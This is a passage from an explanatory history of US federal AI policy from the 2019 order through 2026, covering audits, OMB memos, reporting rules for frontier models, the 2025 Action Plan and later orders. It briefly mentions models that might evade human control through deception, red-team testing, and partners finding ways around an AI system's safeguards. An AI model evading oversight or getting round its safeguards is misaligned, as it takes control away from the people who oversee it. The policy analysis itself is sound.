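Trump's order of December 2020 required the inventories, but Biden's officials had to organize them. Instructions telling agencies what to list and in what format were due in early February 2021 but did not come out until that October, so the first inventories appeared in 2022. In December 2022, Congress wrote the requirement into the Advancing American AI Act.

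Christie Lawrence, Isaac Cui and Daniel Ho of Stanford made the first systematic check of whether these policies had been carried out, in a December 2022 report and a conference paper the next year. They broke the 2019 order, the December 2020 order and the AI in Government Act of 2020, which dealt mainly with agencies' own use of AI, into 45 requirements and searched for public evidence that each had been met. *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance* reported that they could verify fewer than 40%.

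They also found that only five of 41 major agencies had published the plans that the 2020 regulatory memo required. Nearly half of the agencies they examined had published no inventory, including some that were demonstrably using machine learning. The published inventories were inconsistent.

The method can undercount, because an agency may have sent a plan to OMB without publishing it. This matters for requirements that agencies could meet with a private report, but it doesn't excuse a missing inventory, which agencies had to publish.

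The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, had direct access to officials and still found large gaps. In December 2023 it reported on 23 of the largest agencies, excluding the Defense Department. Twenty listed about 1,200 current and planned uses of AI, but only five of the 20 had complete and accurate inventories. GAO made 35 recommendations to 19 agencies. One concerned OMB, which had not issued guidance on agencies' use of AI, though the AI in Government Act had required it by September 2021.

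Most of these deadlines came due under Biden, so Trump's officials do not bear all the blame. They share it for the regulatory plans because OMB finished its memo late, which moved the due date from February 2020 to May 2021. By then a new administration had little reason to press agencies for plans for carrying out its predecessor's light-touch policy.

Agencies blamed the failures on a lack of resources and leadership, which was also the 2019 complaint. NIST told Congress that when Tabassi surveyed agencies about standards, they reported minimal participation, and some wanted to do more but could not because of "limited resources". They consistently said they needed senior leaders behind the work. But agencies have an interest in blaming a lack of money, and publishing a list of software is cheap compared with running a research program.

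Like the 2019 order, the 2023 order could not appropriate money, but it had close attention from the White House. GAO reported in September 2024 that agencies had fully carried out all 13 of the management and staffing requirements it checked. These were mostly tasks such as setting up a council, issuing guidance and planning recruitment, so the result shows little about harder work such as testing AI systems. Still, it suggests that leadership was a larger problem than money for the 2019 order's paperwork, and that money was the larger problem for research and computing.

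### The AI Bill of Rights and OMB's 2024 memo

The clearest change of emphasis came from OSTP, Droegemeier's old office. In October 2022 it published the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which set out five protections for people affected by automated systems:

- safe and effective systems
- protection from algorithmic discrimination
- data privacy
- notice and explanation
- a human alternative, where appropriate

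The 2020 regulatory memo had directed regulators to consider whether a rule was worth its costs. The Blueprint focused instead on the people affected by automated systems. Under it, a job applicant rejected by software should know that an automated system was involved, learn why it reached that result and be able to ask a human to reconsider. But the Blueprint was not legally binding on employers.

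Parts of the Blueprint became binding on the federal government. The 2023 order directed OMB to require safeguards for federal AI drawn from the Blueprint and NIST's framework. OMB did so on 28 March 2024 in memorandum M-24-10 (the 2024 memo), which also supplied, two and a half years late, the guidance required by the AI in Government Act.

The 2024 memo gave each agency 60 days to name a chief AI officer. It kept the yearly inventory and added a duty to identify uses that could affect people's rights or safety. By 1 December 2024, agencies had to assess the likely impact of those uses, test them in realistic conditions, monitor them and train the staff who oversaw them. For uses affecting rights, they also had to look for discrimination, notify people of adverse decisions and, where practicable, let them appeal to a human. An agency that could not comply had to stop using the system unless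 it obtained an extension or a waiver.

The memo went well beyond Trump's December 2020 order and gave some people a way to challenge a decision, something Ryan Calo had wanted in 2019. But it excluded intelligence agencies and national security systems and created no right to sue.

The inventories improved under the new rules. In December 2024, 37 agencies disclosed more than 1,700 uses of AI and marked 227 of them as affecting rights or safety. A Brookings study summarized by Digital Government Hub (2026) found a fivefold rise in publicly reported uses between 2023 and 2025, with "highly uneven" implementation. Some of that rise must come from better reporting, so it does not measure how fast agencies adopted AI.

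Stanford HAI's *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates*, published in January 2025, examined whether agencies had appointed chief AI officers and written the plans the 2024 memo required. It described the record under the earlier orders as "weak and inconsistent". Biden left office less than two months after the main deadline for the memo's stricter rules, too soon to judge whether they protected anyone.

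### Reporting duties for the largest models

Biden's 2023 order required companies developing the most powerful AI models to tell the Commerce Department about their training plans, how they protected a model from theft, and the results of "red-team" tests, in which testers deliberately try to make a model do harm. Biden imposed this requirement under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents powers over industry for national defense. The 2019 initiative had no similar requirement.

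Until the Commerce Department set a permanent threshold, the reporting requirement applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Companies also had to report computing clusters capable of 10²⁰ operations a second. A cluster of that size would reach the general threshold in about 12 days at its theoretical maximum speed, but would take longer in practice because no cluster sustains that speed throughout.

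The order targeted models that might help people make biological or chemical weapons or carry out powerful cyberattacks, or that might evade human control through deception. The 2019 critics had not raised the last risk, and OMB's 2020 regulatory memo had mentioned it only in an appendix.

### Continuity or rupture

The evidence for continuity is mainly institutional. Biden kept the Select Committee, the research institutes, the yearly spending figures and, for a time, Parker. The 2023 update of the national research plan retained all eight strategies from 2019 and added one on international cooperation. The Mercatus Center treated the 2019 order as the guiding document of American AI strategy and the Blueprint as building on it. Even the 2023 order relied on an existing agency, NIST, for new work on safety guidelines. American Action Forum's *Request for Information (RFI) Related to NIST's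 Assignments* (2024) called NIST "an ideal candidate" because of its experience with the risk framework.

Biden's AI policy can be seen as a break with Trump's because it placed different demands on companies and agencies. Trump's orders gave tasks to agencies and told them to be wary of burdening companies, whereas Biden's 2023 order put duties on companies themselves. The 2024 memo required agencies to give up some uses of AI if they could not make them safe. The Blueprint also made unequal treatment a central concern.

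The Biden administration mostly continued the earlier approach to research, standards and coordination, but broke with it on safety and civil rights. The law changed less than the tone, however. Biden did not require companies to obtain a license or pass a test before releasing a model, and he never withdrew the 2020 regulatory memo. The reporting duties were based only on an executive order and an old defense law, not an AI statute. Commerce proposed a permanent rule for quarterly reports in September 2024 but had not finished it when Trump revoked the 2023 order. Counsel Stack's *Definitions* gives the date of the revocation as 20 January 2025.

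## How the 2025 AI Action Plan compares

Trump signed Executive Order 14179 three days after revoking Biden's 2023 order. The new order, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025), is barely two pages long. It sets a federal policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance", gives three officials 180 days to write a plan for doing so, and orders a review of everything agencies had done under the 2023 order. It takes its definition of AI from the National AI Initiative Act, so it avoids the circular definition Baker found in the 2019 order.

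The three officials were Michael Kratsios, Trump's new choice to run OSTP; David Sacks, the president's special adviser for AI and crypto; and the national security adviser. OSTP asked the public for ideas and received 10,000 responses from AI companies, financial firms, civil society groups and Hollywood stars, Kratsios said in CSIS's *Unpacking the White House AI Action Plan with OSTP Director Michael Kratsios* (2025), a transcript of a public event. The White House published the plan on 23 July 2025.

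The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) has three pillars. The first, innovation, covers deregulation, research and wider use of AI. The second, infrastructure, covers data centers, electricity, chip factories and the workers to build them. The third covers diplomacy and security, including exports to allies and controls on what reaches rivals. The plan consists of "Recommended Policy Actions" and has no legal force of its own, but Trump signed three executive orders the day it was released, one for each pillar.

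The plan mentions neither the 2019 order nor the American AI Initiative. Kratsios (2025) linked the plan to the initiative in *AI’ve Got a Plan*, his written testimony to a Senate subcommittee, calling it "a giant leap furthering the first steps" Trump took in 2018 with the initiative. The initiative actually dates from February 2019, as Kratsios had told CSIS six weeks earlier. At that event he described research leadership as the initiative's main focus, said Trump went on to "announce the doubling of AI spending", and credited the country's research effort with leading to ChatGPT. Trump did announce the doubling, but the budget fell short of it, and Kratsios named no federally funded work behind ChatGPT.

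### The two texts compared

| Subject | 2019 order | 2025 plan |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | "Maintaining American Leadership" | "Global dominance", in a race America must win |
| Money | No figure | No figure |
| Research | AI as a priority for research agencies | A new national research plan, automated laboratories, larger scientific data sets |
| Computing and energy | Priority for AI on existing federal computers | Faster permits for data centers, federal land to build on, a stronger grid |
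| Regulation | An OMB memo to guide future rules | Repeal of existing rules; less AI funding for states with "burdensome" laws |
| Standards | A NIST plan for federal participation | Tests of AI models; a revised NIST risk framework |
| Workforce | Fellowships and training, with preference for citizens | AI skills, retraining and skilled trades |
| Allies and exports | "Explore opportunities" for collaboration | Export of the "full AI technology stack"; tighter export controls |
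| Civil liberties and bias | Seven mentions of civil liberties | One mention; AI "free from ideological bias" |
| Severe risks | "Safe testing and deployment" | Tests for cyber and weapons risks, biosecurity, research on how models work |

The change from "leadership" to "dominance" matters most for exports. A country can lead in AI while others build their own, but the plan's goal is for other countries to use American chips, models and applications. Kratsios told CSIS that this idea came out of his first term, when he spent "far too much time" trying to persuade foreign ministers to remove equipment made by the Chinese company Huawei. Many refused, he said, because the United States could not offer a complete package with financing. Under the plan, the Commerce Department is therefore to assemble complete packages for governments to buy.

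The 2025 plan gives allies more attention than the 2019 order did, but sets stricter terms for them. It recommends tools such as "secondary tariffs" if partners supply rivals with technology that the United States withholds. William Carter's 2019 warning about an adversarial tone toward partners fits this passage better than anything in the order he was reviewing.

The infrastructure pillar has almost no counterpart in the 2019 order, which dealt with sharing existing computers. By 2025, electricity and building permits were among the limits on AI, and the plan's slogan for infrastructure is "Build, Baby, Build!" Its workforce proposals therefore include electricians and air-conditioning technicians. They also offer retraining to people who lose jobs to AI, which partly answers Bradford Newman's 2019 complaint about displaced workers. The plan still has no measure to attract foreign researchers.

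### Who pays

The plan recommends investment in basic AI research, automated laboratories, secure computing and test sites, but puts no dollar figure on any of them. NSF is involved in most of these projects. In May 2025, two months before the plan came out, the White House asked Congress to cut NSF's budget for fiscal 2026 by 57%, to $3.9 billion, while keeping funding for the agency's AI and quantum research at current levels.

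This repeated the approach of the February 2020 request, which protected AI and cut the fields around it. That approach poorly suits a plan that is meant to use AI to speed up chemistry, biology and materials science, because those fields also need money for experiments. The plan itself states that AI predictions are "of little use if scientists cannot also increase the scale of experimentation". Congress again refused the proposed cuts and in January 2026 gave NSF $8.75 billion, about 3% less than the year before.

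That same month, Kratsios testified about the plan to the House Science Committee. The Wilson Center, a Washington research institution, reports in its audit *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) that he reduced the plan to three priorities: removing barriers to innovation, securing energy dominance and exporting American technology. These did not include research funding, which he himself had described as the main thrust of the 2019 initiative.

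The lack of public money is easier to defend for data centers than for research. Companies are willing to finance data centers, so the government can help most by issuing permits and providing land. But in 2020 the first Trump administration argued that the federal government should pay for long-term research because companies neglect it, and nothing in the 2025 plan replaces that money.

Some funding has followed the plan. The Wilson Center lists a $400 million network of automated laboratories, $380 million of it from NSF, and about $50 million in retraining grants from the Labor Department. The Energy Department has offered about $1.9 billion for power line upgrades. The National AI Research Resource has supported more than 600 research teams and 6,000 students. The federal government has not created the financial market the plan proposed, in which startups and academics could buy computing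 time without long contracts, as traders buy commodities.

### How much the plan specifies, and how much agencies did

In July 2025 Gregory Allen of CSIS, which had published Carter's complaint about detail in 2019, told Kratsios that most government strategies are lists of "nice things that they wish would happen" and that the AI Action Plan was different. Allen was not a detached reviewer, since he had worked with Kratsios in the first administration and was speaking as his host. He was right that the plan covers far more ground, and it names a lead agency for many of its actions. But it sets no due dates for any of them, and deadlines were the most useful feature of the 2019 order.

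GovCIO Media's *One Year Later* repeats the usual count of "more than 90" actions. The Wilson Center counted 103 recommendations and looked for public evidence of each as of 27 August 2026.

| Status | Recommendations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Completed | 7 | 7% |
| Partially implemented | 54 | 52% |
| In progress | 9 | 9% |
| Not publicly verifiable | 33 | 32% |

"Completed" here means only that an agency produced a public administrative output, which is a modest standard. Departments did best on recommendations they could satisfy by issuing a document, and worst on those that needed construction, appropriations or agreement from companies and foreign governments. The Energy Department had chosen four federal sites for data centers, and two projects had entered a federal program for coordinating permits, but the audit found no completed data center and no new electricity that it could attribute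 to the plan. The Commerce Department had received 78 applications for export packages and had not publicly named a winner.

The Stanford researchers who audited the earlier orders could verify implementation of fewer than 40% of 45 requirements. The Wilson Center found some evidence of progress on 68% of its list after only 13 months, but "partially implemented" is a looser test than Stanford's, and the list contained recommendations rather than requirements. On this evidence, the second Trump administration pushed its plan harder than anyone pushed the 2019 order, though most of the results so far are still paperwork.

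### Rights and "ideological bias"

In 2019, critics used "bias" to mean software that treated some groups of people worse than others. In the 2025 plan, the word means political slant in a chatbot's answers. The plan does not mention civil rights, discrimination or fairness. Its only reference to civil liberties is in a passage on scientific data sets.

To carry out the new policy, the plan recommends that NIST remove references to misinformation, climate change and "Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion" from its AI Risk Management Framework, and that agencies buy large language models only from developers who keep them "objective and free from top-down ideological bias". One of the three companion orders, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", implements the purchasing recommendation.

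The purchasing rule has a reasonable defense. A buyer can specify what it wants, a model that distorts history to satisfy a social goal is a bad tool for a government office, and companies can still sell other models to everyone else. The objection is that someone who works for the president has to decide which answers are neutral. Developers may also find it cheaper to adjust one model for all customers than to maintain a separate version for the government, in which case the rule would affect what the public reads. The list of deletions for NIST makes the objection more credible, since it removes topics associated with one side of American politics in the name of objectivity.

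The National AI Initiative Act limits the plan's instruction to NIST, because it requires NIST to define fairness and bias as part of the framework, and a plan cannot repeal a statute. Companies can also keep testing their software for discrimination, whatever NIST deletes. The greater harm may be to NIST's standing. Companies use the framework as a common reference, and it becomes less useful if each new president edits it.

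### What survived in the agencies

Executive Order 14179 gave OMB 60 days to revise the 2024 memo on federal uses of AI. OMB replaced it in April 2025 with memorandum M-25-21, which the plan credits with "reducing onerous rules". The new memo dropped the separate duty to look for discrimination but kept much of the old structure. Agencies still have chief AI officers and publish inventories. For uses that OMB now calls "high-impact", they must still test systems before deployment, assess their effects, monitor them and offer people a way to appeal.

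The inventories began as a check on agencies. Under the plan, agencies are now to use them to find tools that other agencies already have. The two purposes are compatible, but an agency looking for useful software has little reason to care whether the inventory lists the uses most likely to harm someone.

The AI safety institute that the Biden administration set up at NIST also survived. In June 2025 the Commerce Department dropped "safety" from its name and called it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), but the plan assigned a large part of the plan's safety work to the center.

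### Severe risks

The 2025 plan goes much further than the 2019 order on dangerous capabilities. It acknowledges that "the inner workings of frontier AI systems are poorly understood" and recommends a program led by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, on interpretability (working out why a model produces a given output), control, and resistance to attack. It calls for CAISI to work with developers to test the most advanced models for their ability to help with cyberattacks and with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. It also recommends requiring every institution that receives federal research money to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders and customers, and enforcing this requirement rather than relying on voluntary promises.

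The 2019 order contained nothing like this, and its critics had not asked for it. The plan covers much of the same subject matter as Biden's 2023 order, but where Biden required developers to report their safety tests, CAISI depends on their cooperation. The plan justifies interpretability mainly as a way to make AI usable in defense. It does not discuss the possibility that a system might evade human control, which the 2023 order named.

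The plan's results vary by subject. CAISI has published several model evaluations, including those of the Chinese models DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, though the Wilson Center could not tell from the public record how agencies use the evaluations. Kelley (2026) reported in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* that NIST added a platform in July 2026 that grades models on exclusive data. Biosecurity has seen the least progress. A 2024 screening framework still applies to federally funded life science, but the plan had recommended a new enforcement mechanism and a system for sharing information about suspicious customers, and the Wilson Center found neither.

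### Orders and agreements since the plan

The first major change after the plan concerned state laws. The plan had promised that Washington would not "interfere with states' rights to pass prudent laws". Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025, according to the government's list of orders, *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan*. The order set up a process for identifying state AI laws to challenge and tied that process to federal grants. In January 2026 the Justice Department created a task force solely to contest such laws. Courts will have to decide those cases, because an executive order cannot cancel a state statute. In March the administration asked Congress for a national standard that would override some state AI laws but leave states their powers over matters such as child protection and zoning.

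The second change concerned advanced models. On 2 June 2026, the White House issued Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It returned to the form of the 2019 order, with named officials and short deadlines. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* lists these for each task. Most of the tasks concern defending government networks and critical infrastructure against AI-assisted attacks.

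Under section 3, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using classified tests of their hacking ability. Biden's reporting rule had relied on the amount of computing used in training, which is easier to measure but is a weaker guide to what a model can do. Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release a covered model to other trusted partners. An earlier draft had specified 90 days, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). The scheme is voluntary, and the order expressly rules out using the section to create a licensing requirement. The administration finished the scheme's framework in August but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), so outsiders could not judge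 how demanding it was.

The government intervened more than these texts suggest. According to the Wilson Center, in June 2026 it used an export control to temporarily restrict foreigners' access to a new Anthropic system after the company's partners reported ways around its safeguards. No one had proposed anything like this in 2019. A year after the plan's release, MLex, a regulatory news service, wrote that the White House's approach to security had "veered from that policy document" and was unsettling markets.

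A run of safety failures at AI companies followed that summer. On 29 September Trump announced a safety accord with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) described it as a single page with four levels of checks, including outside reviews and supervision by independent directors. Trump called it "morally binding". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it but called it only "a start", while Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were taking responsibility. The accord goes beyond the 2019 initiative, which asked nothing of AI developers, but it leaves the companies to enforce it on themselves.

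The same day, Trump ordered the government to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" (White House, *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence*, 2026). By November, NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2026), a draft guide to attacks on AI, was using "SI" for the systems it covered. Researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for machines far more capable than people, so the order has revived the 2019 problem of definition in a new form. The National AI Initiative Act still uses the old term, which only Congress can change.

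In October Trump created a task force to coordinate federal AI policy. He put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of it instead of OSTP, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Curi (2026) wrote in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* that the group has to reconcile officials who want some oversight with others who fear it would slow the industry. She also reported that the Commerce Department had already run voluntary reviews of top models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

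*White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force held its first official meeting on 15 October and commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on three kinds of risk. Two of these, cybersecurity and biosecurity, were already in the 2025 plan. The third is "model control and accountability". The group has 120 days to finish its work, until mid-February 2027.
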